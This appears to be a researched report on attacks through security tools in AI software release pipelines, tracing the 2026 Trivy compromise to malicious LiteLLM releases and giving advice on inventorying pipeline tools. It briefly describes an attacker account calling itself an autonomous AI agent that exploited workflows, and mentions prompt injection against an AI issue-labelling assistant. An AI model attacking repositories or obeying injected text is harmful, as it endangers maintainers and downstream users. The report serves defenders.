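# Security tools as a way into AI software release pipelines

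## How a release pipeline works and why attackers target its security tools

A release pipeline is the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software each time its code changes. Programmers usually call it CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. Makers of AI software use pipelines to publish Python packages, container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) and files of model weights (the numbers learned in training). A pipeline needs credentials to publish. It also runs a lot of code that the project's developers did not write, such as vulnerability scanners, ready-made build steps from other projects and, more recently, AI assistants that sort bug reports and review code.

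An attacker who takes over one of these tools can use whatever credentials the tool can reach, and may be able to publish a release under the project's name. In March 2026, attackers hijacked the security scanner Trivy, which led to malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that applications use to send requests to many companies' AI models.

### From a code change to a published release

Most of the attacks described below involve GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting site GitHub. Suppose a developer fixes a bug in an AI library on GitHub and records the fix as a commit, a snapshot of the project's files. Git, the version-control program, computes the commit's hash, a long string of characters that changes if anything in the snapshot changes. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commit into the project's main branch.

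A workflow is a file in the code repository that lists what the pipeline should do and which events start it, such as opening a pull request. GitHub divides each workflow into jobs and each job into steps. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, which on GitHub's hosted service is a newly created virtual machine. The steps of a job share the runner, so one step can test the program that an earlier step built. For the same reason, a tool running as one step can often read what the other steps have left on the machine.

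A step either runs a command that the developers wrote or calls an action, a reusable piece of pipeline code that usually belongs to someone else. The workflow names the action and a version, and the runner downloads the code when the job runs. The version is often a tag, a name such as "v5" that points to a commit. The action's owner, or anyone who breaks into the owner's repository, can move the tag to a different commit at any time. GitHub's *Secure use* recommends giving the full commit hash instead, because a hash always refers to the same code. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) counted 85,774 repositories that have workflows referring to actions without a hash and that are behind packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python.

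Most jobs also need credentials. GitHub issues each job a token for acting on the repository, and the workflow can limit what the token permits. The project stores other credentials, such as cloud keys and publishing tokens, as secrets, which the pipeline supplies to a job at run time. GitHub conceded in its security roadmap for Actions (2026) that secrets scoped to a whole repository or organisation are difficult to use safely. Token permissions are often too broad as well. Nesbitt found excessive permissions in 102,235 repositories, which is an upper bound on the number actually exposed, because a workflow file does not show every setting that might stop an attack.

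After the tests pass and a colleague approves the change, the developer merges it. When the maintainers decide to release a new version, another workflow builds the product and uploads it to a registry, where users can download it. Python packages go to PyPI, container images commonly to Docker Hub, and model files to Hugging Face.

Attackers most want the credential for that upload. Traditionally it was a long-lived token, stored as a secret and usable by anyone who copied it. PyPI's *GitHub Actions token exfiltration* (2025) describes attackers who altered workflows in many repositories to send such tokens to outside servers. The attackers obtained some tokens but do not appear to have used them on PyPI. PyPI invalidated all the affected tokens.

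Registries now offer short-lived credentials instead, under an arrangement that PyPI and Hugging Face call trusted publishing. It works in three moves:

1. The pipeline service signs a statement of which repository and workflow is running.
2. The registry checks that statement against the publisher that the project registered in advance.
3. If they match, the registry returns a token that soon expires.

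A token from PyPI lasts 15 minutes, and one from Docker also expires within minutes. Hugging Face extended the method to model repositories on June 8, 2026 (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). In its small working example, *published-from-gitlab*, whenever the main branch changes on GitLab, another code host, the pipeline fetches a token valid for one model repository and uploads the files.

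Trusted publishing removes the stored token, but it does not help much if hostile code is already running in the job that requests the short-lived token. In *Security model*, PyPI tells maintainers to guard a trusted publisher as they would an API token, because a weakness in the registered workflow can amount to a stolen credential.

### Triggers that an outsider can set off

Anyone with a GitHub account can copy a public repository, change the copy (called a fork) and open a pull request from it. The project's maintainers want to test the contribution before reading every line, which means running a stranger's code.

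The usual event for this is `pull_request`. GitHub explains in *Securely using pull_request_target* that this event runs the contribution's version of the workflow file, which the stranger may have rewritten. GitHub limits the risk by giving the job a read-only token and withholding the project's other secrets.

Some jobs, such as labeling an outsider's pull request, need more than a read-only token. For these, GitHub created `pull_request_target`, a privileged trigger that lets an outsider's pull request start a job with the project's own permissions or secrets. By default, GitHub takes both the workflow file and the code from the project's main branch, so the outsider can start the job but cannot change what it runs.

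The protection fails when a workflow's author overrides that default. In GitHub's example, one step fetches the contributor's version of the code and the next runs `make test`, which follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. Because the Makefile now comes from the contributor, an attacker only has to put commands in it and open a pull request for those commands to run with access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". The attack can also work without an obvious build step, since installing a dependency or loading a configuration file can run code.

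| Event | Who can set it off | Workflow file used | Secrets | Job token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | People with write access | The branch they pushed to | Yes | Usually read and write |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | The contributor's version | No | Read-only |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | The project's main branch | Yes | Usually read and write |

Other events carry a similar risk. `issue_comment` fires when anyone comments on an issue, and `workflow_run` starts a privileged job after another workflow, which may have handled a fork's files. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* rates `workflow_run` as high risk and a misconfigured `pull_request_target` as critical.

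Astral, a company that makes Python development tools, traces the compromises of the computer-vision package Ultralytics, the action tj-actions and the build tool Nx to familiar weaknesses like these. In Nesbitt's figures, dangerous triggers appeared in only 7,025 of the PyPI repositories, less than a tenth of the number with unpinned actions, yet they accounted for eight published security advisories, compared with four for unpinned actions.

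GitHub has begun to change the defaults. In June 2026, its standard action for fetching code began refusing the most common unsafe uses of `pull_request_target` (GitHub, 2026), but the check does not cover workflows that fetch the contribution with an ordinary Git command. GitHub then announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would block the event from that date unless a policy expressly allowed it, while private repositories would keep the old behaviour. Two security developers at the Python Software Foundation defended the maintainers caught by such attacks, saying that the unsafe version of a workflow is "one line away from the safe one" (quoted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'*, 2026).

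### Scanners, third-party actions and AI assistants

The scanner Trivy checks container images, file systems and infrastructure settings for known vulnerabilities, while other scanners look for leaked passwords or for mistakes in the workflows themselves. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine scanners that examine workflow files, found that none covered all ten weaknesses it had classified, and stressed the value of combining them. Combining scanners is sensible for finding mistakes, but each one adds another outside program to a project's pipeline.

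A scanner needs to read the code or image it checks and perhaps post its findings, but it rarely needs to publish. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes scanners as requiring broad read access by design, including access to environment variables, configuration files and the runner's memory. Scanners probably don't need the runner's memory, since checking an image for known vulnerabilities takes only the image and a list of vulnerabilities. A scanner can read that memory because it shares a machine with the other steps, but a project can run the scanner on a separate one.

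Third-party actions vary more in the access they need. An action that fetches the code needs read access to the repository, one that logs in to a cloud provider needs an identity there, and one that uploads a release needs the publishing credential. Actions tend to get more access than they need. Cipriani (2026) points out in *GitHub Actions is a trap* that GitHub's own action for fetching code by default leaves the job's token where later steps can find it.

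GitHub warns that one compromised action could reach every secret in the repository and might use the job token to write to the repository. But Fares and colleagues report that, by default, the service gives secrets only to the jobs authorised to have them. The warning therefore applies best to projects that run all their work in one job or let several jobs share a machine.

AI coding assistants are the newest tools in the pipeline, where they label issues, review pull requests and propose fixes. To do this, they need the relevant text and code, a way to call the model, and a token that lets them comment, label or push changes. Organisations can restrict who may start workflows on GitHub, and GitHub (2026) now lists its assistant Copilot among those actors, alongside human users and other automated accounts. Unlike a scanner, an assistant takes in free text, much of it from strangers, and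 its next step depends partly on that text.

### Why defensive tools make good targets

Projects commonly set a scanner to run automatically on every pull request and every release, so an attacker who controls the scanner gets code running in each of those projects whenever the scan runs. According to Trend Micro, thousands of projects had built the Trivy scanner into their pipelines.

Policy often keeps the scanner in the pipeline. Security guides recommend such checks, as OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* does for static analysis of workflows. An organisation can also block all merges until a chosen workflow has succeeded. GitHub extended this rule to workflows started by the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger in *Requiring workflows with rulesets now supports the pull_request_target trigger* (2023). A newer rule, which GitHub introduced in *Block pull requests with exposed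 secrets from merging* (2026), blocks a pull request from merging until a scan for leaked credentials has finished. These rules stop developers from skipping a check, whether they are in a hurry or distrust the scanner.

A hijacked scanner can still complete its scan. The Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* recounts that in the Trivy attack, the malicious code ran before the real scanning logic and then let the workflow continue, so affected runs looked normal. A green tick next to a security check shows that the check finished, but not what else ran in the same step.

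Where a scanner runs matters as much as what it does. Cipriani notes that LiteLLM ran Trivy in the same pipeline that published its package, so a tool meant to read code shared a system with the release credentials.

Any popular tool that runs near credentials is worth attacking. In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, an action with no security function, and according to Fares and colleagues compromised tens of thousands of workflows that had not pinned it. Trend Micro therefore goes a little too far in calling scanners "uniquely dangerous" targets, but security tools do tend to be popular and to run near credentials, and they are harder to switch off than most tools.

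### Poisoned, tricked or misconfigured

An attacker can poison a tool's release by changing the tool at its source, so that its users run the altered copy. An early example is the attack on Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021) reports that, beginning on January 31, 2021, an attacker altered the script that customers' pipelines ran to upload their results, so that it also extracted environment variables, where pipelines often hold credentials. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) reports that the change went unnoticed until April 1, when a customer found that the script's hash didn't match the published one.

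Attackers now do the same thing through tags. Fares and colleagues report that in March 2026 an attacker tampered with a tag of the official action from Xygeni, a security company, and gained remote control of the runners of repositories that referred to the action as "v5". The attack required no change to the repositories' own workflows.

Attackers can also exploit an unaltered tool through the content it inspects. For example, if a workflow pastes the title of a pull request into a shell command, a contributor can write a title that ends the intended command and starts another. With an AI assistant, the hostile text can be ordinary prose, a technique known as prompt injection. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an exploit chain that began with an assistant that labelled issues for OpenAI's coding tool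 Codex.

Attackers can exploit a misconfigured tool without a poisoned release or a clever input. The tool works as intended, but the project has given it too much access or started it from the wrong event. Trivy's developers made this mistake in their own pipeline. *Reviewing GitHub Actions workflows & tokens*, a post on the Julia programming language's forum, explains that they used `pull_request_target` to label and assign issues, and had left a comment in the file urging care. Someone later moved one setup step into a separate file in the repository to tidy up the workflow. GitHub protects the main workflow file from an outsider's edits but not the other files it calls, so the attacker changed the separate file and opened a pull request.

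The right defence depends on whether attackers altered the tool or gave an unaltered tool hostile input. Pinning a tool to a commit hash would have kept Xygeni's altered code out of a pipeline, but it doesn't help when the correct version of an assistant reads a hostile issue or the correct version of a workflow runs a stranger's file. One failure can also cause another in somebody else's pipeline. Trivy's misconfigured workflow exposed a credential, attackers then poisoned Trivy's releases, and projects that had not misconfigured their own triggers ran the malicious code.

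## How the Trivy scanner compromise reached AI software in March 2026

Attackers exploited an unsafe workflow in Trivy's code repository, then used credentials from one break-in to carry out the next. In less than four weeks, this led to malicious releases of LiteLLM. A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the March attacks. Published accounts disagree about who committed the first theft, in February, and about how the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

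### The token stolen in February

Aqua Security, a security software company, develops Trivy as a free open-source project. A misconfigured Trivy workflow, "API Diff Check", let outsiders run commands with access to Aqua's secrets by replacing a setup file. Boost Security, which scans public workflows for such mistakes, had detected this one on November 29, 2025, three months before the attack.

Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* (2026) traces the first theft to a throwaway GitHub account of that name. At 00:18 UTC on February 27, its user opened a pull request to Trivy, then added commands to the setup file and closed the request, all within about a minute. The commands searched the runner's memory for secrets and sent them to an outside web address, which last received data at 00:27. Boost Security believes this delivery most likely contained the token of aqua-bot, an automated account Aqua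 used for maintenance.

A second account, hackerbot-claw, attacked the same workflow a day later. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, dates the successful run to 03:28 UTC on February 28. Nineteen minutes later, the intruder pushed a commit to Trivy's repository with a stolen token and no pull request. The intruder also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious file to the marketplace page of Trivy's code-editor extension.

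The token was valuable because Aqua had used it widely. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* (2026) found it in at least 33 workflows across Aqua's repositories, and the attackers' later activity showed that it could write to several of those repositories. A mistake in one workflow therefore put at risk Trivy's releases and the separate actions that other projects use to run Trivy.

### Was hackerbot-claw responsible?

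Sharma attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw. SafeDep's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) does too, but dates the theft to the pull request of February 27. Boost Security recovered the commit behind that request and found that it came from the account MegaGame10418, so SafeDep probably names the wrong account. However, one of Trivy's maintainers concluded from Aqua's audit logs that the same attacker was likely behind both accounts.

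Sources also disagree about whether TeamPCP was involved this early. Otto (2026) says in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos* that the group stole the token, but doesn't give the evidence. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that hackerbot-claw stole it and that TeamPCP used the remaining access three weeks later. Aqua's own report refers only to "attackers". Both user accounts ran code in a job that held the token, so two unrelated people could each have taken a copy.

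The hackerbot-claw account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", a model made by Anthropic, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma accepts this description, while Datadog, one of the targets, writes only that the attacker "claimed" to be an AI agent. Datadog counted 16 pull requests across nine repositories, while Sharma counted at least 12 across at least seven.

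The attacker's behaviour suggests automation. Sharma found that the attacker used five techniques, including hiding commands in a branch name and in file names. The attacker also made six attempts on one repository in 18 hours, correcting errors between attempts. But a person with an AI coding tool could have done the same, and a GitHub profile is weak evidence because its owner can write anything in it.

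If Boost Security's timing is right, the token had left Aqua's runner more than a day before hackerbot-claw's successful run. The flaw was well known, and Boost Security says its free scanner would easily have found it. AI may have helped the attacker search more repositories, but this theft didn't require it.

### Poisoned releases on March 19

Aqua Security disclosed the February intrusion on March 1 and replaced its credentials. In *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company acknowledged that the replacement was incomplete and that the attackers kept some access through credentials that still worked.

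In an early article for Boost Security, Proulx (2026) wrote that Aqua had probably never replaced the stolen token, but later corrected this. Scheduled jobs that relied on the token had begun to fail on February 28 and recovered on March 1, which is what would happen if someone had revoked the old token and then installed a new one. Proulx did not settle how the attackers got back in. Aqua attributed their return to a surviving credential but did not say which one.

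The attackers seem to have prepared for at least several days. ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) records that on March 10 someone created a GitHub account whose only public activity was copying two repositories, Trivy's and the one for GitHub's standard action for fetching code. The attackers later planted forged commits in both. A commit to Trivy's main program under aqua-bot's name is dated March 16, but this is weak evidence of early preparation because the attackers forged dates on other commits.

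At 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attackers used aqua-bot to start Trivy's release pipeline. They had altered the build instructions, so the pipeline added a credential stealer to version 0.69.4 and published that version on GitHub and in three container registries. Boost Security at first reported that Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, had also distributed the malicious version. Proulx withdrew that claim too, because Homebrew compiles Trivy from its source files and the malicious code entered only during the build on GitHub.

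The attackers also moved the tags of two actions, `trivy-action`, which runs the scanner, and `setup-trivy`, which installs it. Aqua reports 76 altered `trivy-action` tags in one place and 75 in another, and Proulx reports 75. Everyone agrees that the attackers left only tag 0.35.0 unchanged. More than 10,000 workflows referred to `trivy-action`, and any project that used an altered tag would have run the attackers' code at its next scan.

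The altered actions took secrets from memory on GitHub's own runners. On machines that companies ran themselves, the actions searched more than 50 locations for cloud keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and similar files. They encrypted the stolen data and sent it to a web domain that differed from Aqua's name by two swapped letters. If that failed and a suitable token was available, they created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the encrypted data there.

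Aqua says it identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, but it also warns that `trivy-action` remained unsafe until 05:40 the next morning. Meanwhile, the attackers made it harder for users to find out what was happening by deleting the online discussion of the February intrusion and flooding its replacement with empty praise from dozens of accounts. Two accounts posted taunts that named TeamPCP.

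The stealer also contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua notes that another group could have planted the name, but finds the attribution to TeamPCP plausible because the code resembled TeamPCP's earlier tools.

### npm, Docker Hub and Checkmarx

Some of the stolen credentials were publishing tokens for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The attackers used them to release a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Each infected package could expose more tokens, which the worm used to infect more packages.

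Estimates of the worm's size vary. Kudelski Security's *Investigating two variants of the Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports 28 infected packages, while SafeDep reports more than 64 malicious releases within 60 seconds. The counts may date from different times, since a worm's total grows as it spreads.

On March 22, the attackers targeted Aqua again. At about 16:00 UTC they uploaded two more malicious Trivy images, labelled 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, directly to Docker Hub. Later that evening they made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua had removed the malicious files from March 19 but had not yet blocked every way into its accounts.

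Aqua reports no sign that the attack reached its commercial products. The company builds those on separate systems that share no secrets or pipelines with the open-source project, and it delays and reviews updates from Trivy before using them.

The attackers next targeted Checkmarx, another security company, which makes KICS, a scanner that looks for dangerous settings in the files that configure cloud systems. On March 23, they poisoned the GitHub action that runs KICS. The exposure lasted about four hours, according to Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP’s Five-Day Siege* (2026). Kudelski Security reports that the campaign also reached extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace for code-editor add-ons.

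Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attackers used the same infrastructure against Checkmarx as in the rest of the campaign. LiteLLM's list of warning signs includes a domain imitating Checkmarx's name, further evidence that the attacks on Checkmarx and LiteLLM were connected.

### What the attackers added to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use. Applications send it requests in one standard format, and it converts each request to the format the chosen provider expects, sends it on and returns the answer. It can reach more than 100 models, according to Krebs (2026) in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*.

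Each provider uses a key to identify whom to bill, so the gateway needs a key for every provider the company uses. Developers then don't have to put keys in each application, but an attacker who can read the gateway's settings may get all the keys at once. Google warns that stolen AI keys could help attackers get further into a victim's systems, and that access to a company's internal AI tools could help them find and extract sensitive data.

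BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, also kept many keys together in its own pipeline, probably because it tests LiteLLM against many providers' services. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the pipeline's security-testing job had access to more than 230 secrets. They included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and dozens of other services, along with production database addresses and the credentials for publishing to PyPI.

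At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. They had put a credential stealer in `proxy_server.py`, part of the code for running LiteLLM as a gateway. The stealer ran when a program loaded that file, so someone who had installed the package but used only its other functions might have avoided it.

Thirteen minutes later, the attackers published version 1.82.8, which closed that gap. It added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Whenever Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in its package folder. Developers normally use these files to tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Once someone had installed version 1.82.8, the stealer ran every time any Python program started in that environment, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

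This made the attack more powerful but also helped expose it. The stealer started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings. If the attackers had tested this version properly, the stealer might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

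A user posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. An hour later, someone used the account of Krrish Dholakia, BerriAI's chief executive, to close the warning without comment. Boost Security concludes that the attackers controlled the account by then, because within minutes someone also used it to make 70 private BerriAI repositories public.

They also buried the warning under automated praise, as they had done with Trivy. Boost Security found that 89 of the 95 spam accounts it had sampled from the Trivy discussion were also among the 123 that commented on LiteLLM's. This overlap and the repeated use of TeamPCP's name make a single group much more likely, although different criminals could have rented the same accounts.

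### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked further installations. Many later accounts repeat this figure. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) gives about three hours and puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC. PyPI (2026) measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

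PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI ran the quarantine and its timing agrees with the other records. If the window opened at 10:39, PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, shortly after the public warning on GitHub, and quarantined the package at about 13:11. A 40-minute window would have closed at 11:19, before that warning appeared. Boost Security also notes that LiteLLM had not withdrawn the package when the attackers closed the warning at 12:49.

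The number of installations is less certain. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, and that 40 to 50 percent of those installations fetched the latest version because the user had not specified a version. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, that would be roughly 100,000 to 130,000 installations of the latest version. Many were probably automated jobs on short-lived machines, so the number of affected organisations would be far lower.

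Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists several AI frameworks that depend on it, including CrewAI, DSPy and MLflow, and a user who installed one of these could have received the malicious version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

For someone checking old pipeline logs, these are the best available times, all in UTC:

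| Malicious component | From | Until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `trivy-action`, all tags except 0.35.0 | March 19, 17:43 | March 20, 05:40 | Aqua Security |
| `setup-trivy` | March 19, 17:43 | March 19, 21:44 | Aqua Security |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 | March 19, 21:42 | Aqua Security |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | March 22, 15:43 | March 23, 01:40 | SOCRadar |
| KICS action | March 23, 12:58 | March 23, about 16:50 | Phoenix Security |
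| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24, 10:39 | March 24, about 13:11 | Calculated from PyPI's figures |

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) recommends checking every installation up to 16:00 on March 24, by which time PyPI had deleted the files. The wider window is safer because a company's own package cache could have kept supplying a malicious version after the quarantine.

The security firm CloudSEK, cited by Krebs, reported that the LiteLLM attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. But SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisations in the stolen data and found that 95 percent first appeared before March 24, while LiteLLM was still clean. Most of these organisations must have lost their data before the LiteLLM attack, probably through Trivy. SOCRadar also warns that a match in the data shows possible exposure and doesn't prove that anyone used the credentials.

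The earliest record dates from 18:05 on March 19. According to Aqua's timeline, the altered actions were available by then but Trivy 0.69.4 was not, so the first thefts probably came through the actions. But GitLab pipelines, which don't normally run GitHub's actions, appear in the data almost as often as GitHub pipelines, so the poisoned scanner probably accounts for many of the GitLab records. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations and Amazon cloud keys from 321 among the secrets.

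### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame a compromised copy of Trivy in LiteLLM's pipeline and give three causes:

1. **Shared environment.** All of LiteLLM's pipeline steps ran on the service CircleCI in a common environment, so a scanner could reach credentials intended for publishing.
2. **Static credentials.** The pipeline stored long-lived publishing credentials for PyPI and two container registries as environment variables.
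3. **Unpinned Trivy.** The security scan installed whichever version of Trivy was current, without specifying an exact one.

On this account, the malicious Trivy read the environment variables during a scan, and the attackers used the stolen PyPI credential to upload their own packages. The upload fits the evidence well, since LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch and Boost Security found no GitHub release tags for the two versions. The attackers seem to have bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded directly to PyPI, although SOCRadar says in one passage that the pipeline built and published the two versions.

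The first step is harder to confirm. LiteLLM's scan installed Trivy through apt, a standard package installer for Linux. Boost Security checked the logs of a sample of these jobs from March 19 to March 24, and every one had received version 0.69.3, which was clean. Aqua also didn't list the apt repository among the places where it removed malicious files.

Boost Security then looked for other routes and found that LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use `trivy-action`, so the altered tags could not have affected them. This contradicts Red Sky Alliance's claim that the attackers got in through a poisoned Trivy action. Boost Security also found no workflow that an outsider could have exploited to steal the credentials, the way someone had at Trivy.

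Trivy could still be the source. A developer might have downloaded version 0.69.4 from GitHub, or another job might have used the poisoned container image. Boost Security considers these the most likely explanations if Trivy was involved, but it could not identify the machine. A LiteLLM maintainer publicly blamed Trivy on the day of the attack but linked to a page that drew on outside research, including Boost Security's, so the statement may not be independent confirmation from inside the company.

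LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to confirm the source. Google later reported that Mandiant had worked on many incidents connected with the campaign. Google named compromised PyPI packages and malicious pull requests as TeamPCP's ways in across the campaign as a whole, but did not say how TeamPCP got into LiteLLM.

The first two causes are serious whichever route the attackers took, because together they left long-lived publishing credentials where a scanner could read them. The evidence for the third cause is weaker. LiteLLM was right to begin pinning its tools, but if the scan jobs received only clean copies of Trivy, pinning it in those jobs would not have stopped this attack.

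### TeamPCP after LiteLLM

Datadog Security Labs dates the next attack on PyPI to March 27, when TeamPCP compromised the official Python package of Telnyx, a telephone-services company. SOCRadar also attributes a later compromise of Bitwarden's command-line program to the group. Bitwarden makes a password manager, an even more direct target for credential thieves than a vulnerability scanner.

In May, a self-spreading program called mini Shai-Hulud reached software from the French AI company Mistral, among others. That month TeamPCP also claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories after a GitHub developer installed a poisoned code extension. Google reports that the group made money from stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

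Australian police arrested two men in August and charged them with a combined 14 offences. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that the authorities call both men "principal participants" in TeamPCP. Neither man has been convicted, and police have not ruled out more arrests.

Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP is a community of individually skilled hackers with no single operator. If so, the name doesn't show whether the people who attacked LiteLLM in March were involved in the theft of Trivy's token in February. After the source code of one version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared online in May, TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used it to carry out the largest supply-chain attack.

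## Listing what each tool can reach and deciding whether to keep it

LiteLLM blamed the March attack partly on a shared environment and stored publishing credentials. Both were visible in its pipeline settings before the attack. A team can look for the same weaknesses in its own pipeline by listing the tools that run there, including third-party actions, programs that a step installs, and AI assistants.

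### Making the inventory

The inventory needs one row for each tool in each job. A scanner that runs in three jobs gets three rows, because different credentials may be within its reach each time. Each row has six entries:

1. Who publishes the tool, since anyone who can release a new version can put new code into the pipeline.
2. How the job fetches it, and whether by hash, tag, branch or simply the newest version. Actions appear after the word `uses` in a GitHub workflow. Programs installed by a command are easier to miss. LiteLLM's security-test job installed Trivy with a single `apt-get` line.
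3. What it can read, including code, secrets, and files left by earlier steps.
4. What it can write. On GitHub, a job that doesn't declare its permissions inherits a default set, so a missing entry in the workflow file doesn't mean the job has no permissions.
5. Where it can send data. Hosted runners normally allow connections to any address, although a scanner may only need to download its list of vulnerabilities.
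6. What else runs on the same runner.

Making this list is quick for most workflows. Fares and colleagues collected workflows from large technology companies and found a median of three calls to actions and one job per workflow. One workflow for Meta's database RocksDB made 131 calls, but 95 were to actions in its own repository. Because the median is one job, every tool in at least half of the workflows shares a runner with all the others.

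An action can call other actions, so the team should open each action's own file and list the actions it calls too. Most workflow scanners look only at the actions a workflow calls directly.

The inventory should also cover systems outside the pipeline that hold credentials for it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, to an experimental platform for running AI coding agents. The platform needed only limited access to the relevant repositories to open pull requests, but it held an unrestricted token from the account of the GitHub organisation's owner.

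On May 27, someone accidentally published the agent platform's master key in a public repository. LiteLLM soon noticed and overwrote the commit, but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and take the owner's token. The attacker then ran workflows that collected more secrets, and on October 21 LiteLLM's own pipeline published a malicious version. A list of everything that held a GitHub token would have included the agent platform, which a list of build steps would have missed.

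### Measuring the blast radius

A tool's blast radius is everything an attacker could read or change after taking it over. Besides the secrets that a workflow passes to the tool by name, the team should count whatever any process on the runner can reach, including environment variables, other programs' memory, files on disk, and any internal network the machine can use.

The malicious LiteLLM package collected environment variables, cloud credentials and SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) from wherever it was running, according to CircleCI's *Reminder* to its customers. It could therefore steal credentials that nobody had given to LiteLLM.

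A hostile tool in one job can also alter what a later job publishes, if the later job uses a file saved by the first without checking it. Some workflows also pass all of the repository's secrets to another workflow. Fares and colleagues give an example from the web framework Next.js, where the line `secrets: inherit` does this.

A team can run `compgen -e` in Bash to list the names of a job's environment variables without printing their values. On GitHub, the team should also search the workflow for references to secrets, because a secret can be in the runner's memory without being an environment variable.

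### The 230 secrets in LiteLLM's security-test job

Boost Security published such a list for the LiteLLM job that ran Trivy. CircleCI had hidden the values in its logs, but the names show roughly what each entry was for. The table below sorts the entries by what an attacker could do with them.

| Use to an attacker | Examples from the job | Needed to run Trivy? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish software or change code | PyPI password and token, Docker Hub password, two GitHub tokens, possibly the Hugging Face token | No |
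| Spend money | Keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and other AI services; Amazon, Azure and Google cloud keys | No |
| Expose data | Database addresses, Redis passwords, storage keys, Slack and Snowflake tokens | No |
| Obtain more secrets | Tokens for the secret stores HashiCorp Vault and Infisical, master key for a LiteLLM gateway | No |
| Little use alone | Time limits, port numbers, cloud regions, web addresses | No |

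Some credentials belong in more than one row, since an attacker with a cloud key can both run up a bill and open a storage bucket. The tokens for secret stores deserve particular attention because an attacker could use them to get credentials that are not on the list. Boost Security advised BerriAI to replace these tokens early and to check both stores' logs for unauthorised access.

The number 230 somewhat overstates the problem because dozens of the entries are ordinary settings. The names also do not show how much each token could do. Boost Security describes the database addresses as production ones, but the name `PROXY_UNIT_TEST_DATABASE_URL` suggests at least one was for testing.

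Trivy probably needed none of these secrets, because the program and its list of vulnerabilities are public. If the image had been in a private registry, Trivy would have needed one login that could read it. Other tests in the same job may have needed a database or a model key, but they could have run elsewhere.

The sampled runs of this job installed a clean copy of Trivy. The list therefore shows which secrets a hijacked scanner could have taken from the job, but it doesn't prove that the attackers took them there.

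### How well scanners find workflow mistakes

The inventory shows how much damage attackers could do if they took over a tool. To decide whether to keep the tool, a team also needs to know how much it finds. For scanners that check workflow files, the best evidence is a comparison of nine scanners by Fares and colleagues. They sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten classes of weakness and ran the scanners on 2,722 workflows from nine large companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

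A manual check of 54 of the workflows found at least one weakness in 50 of them. The results served as a reference for judging the scanners.

| Class of weakness | What it means | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | The version of a tool can change without notice | 330 |
| Excessive permission | A job can do more than it needs to | 35 |
| Hardening gap | The workflow runs no security checks | 29 |
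| Runner compatibility | Outdated or invalid settings may make a job fail or be skipped | 18 |
| Injection | Outside text can become a command | 14 |
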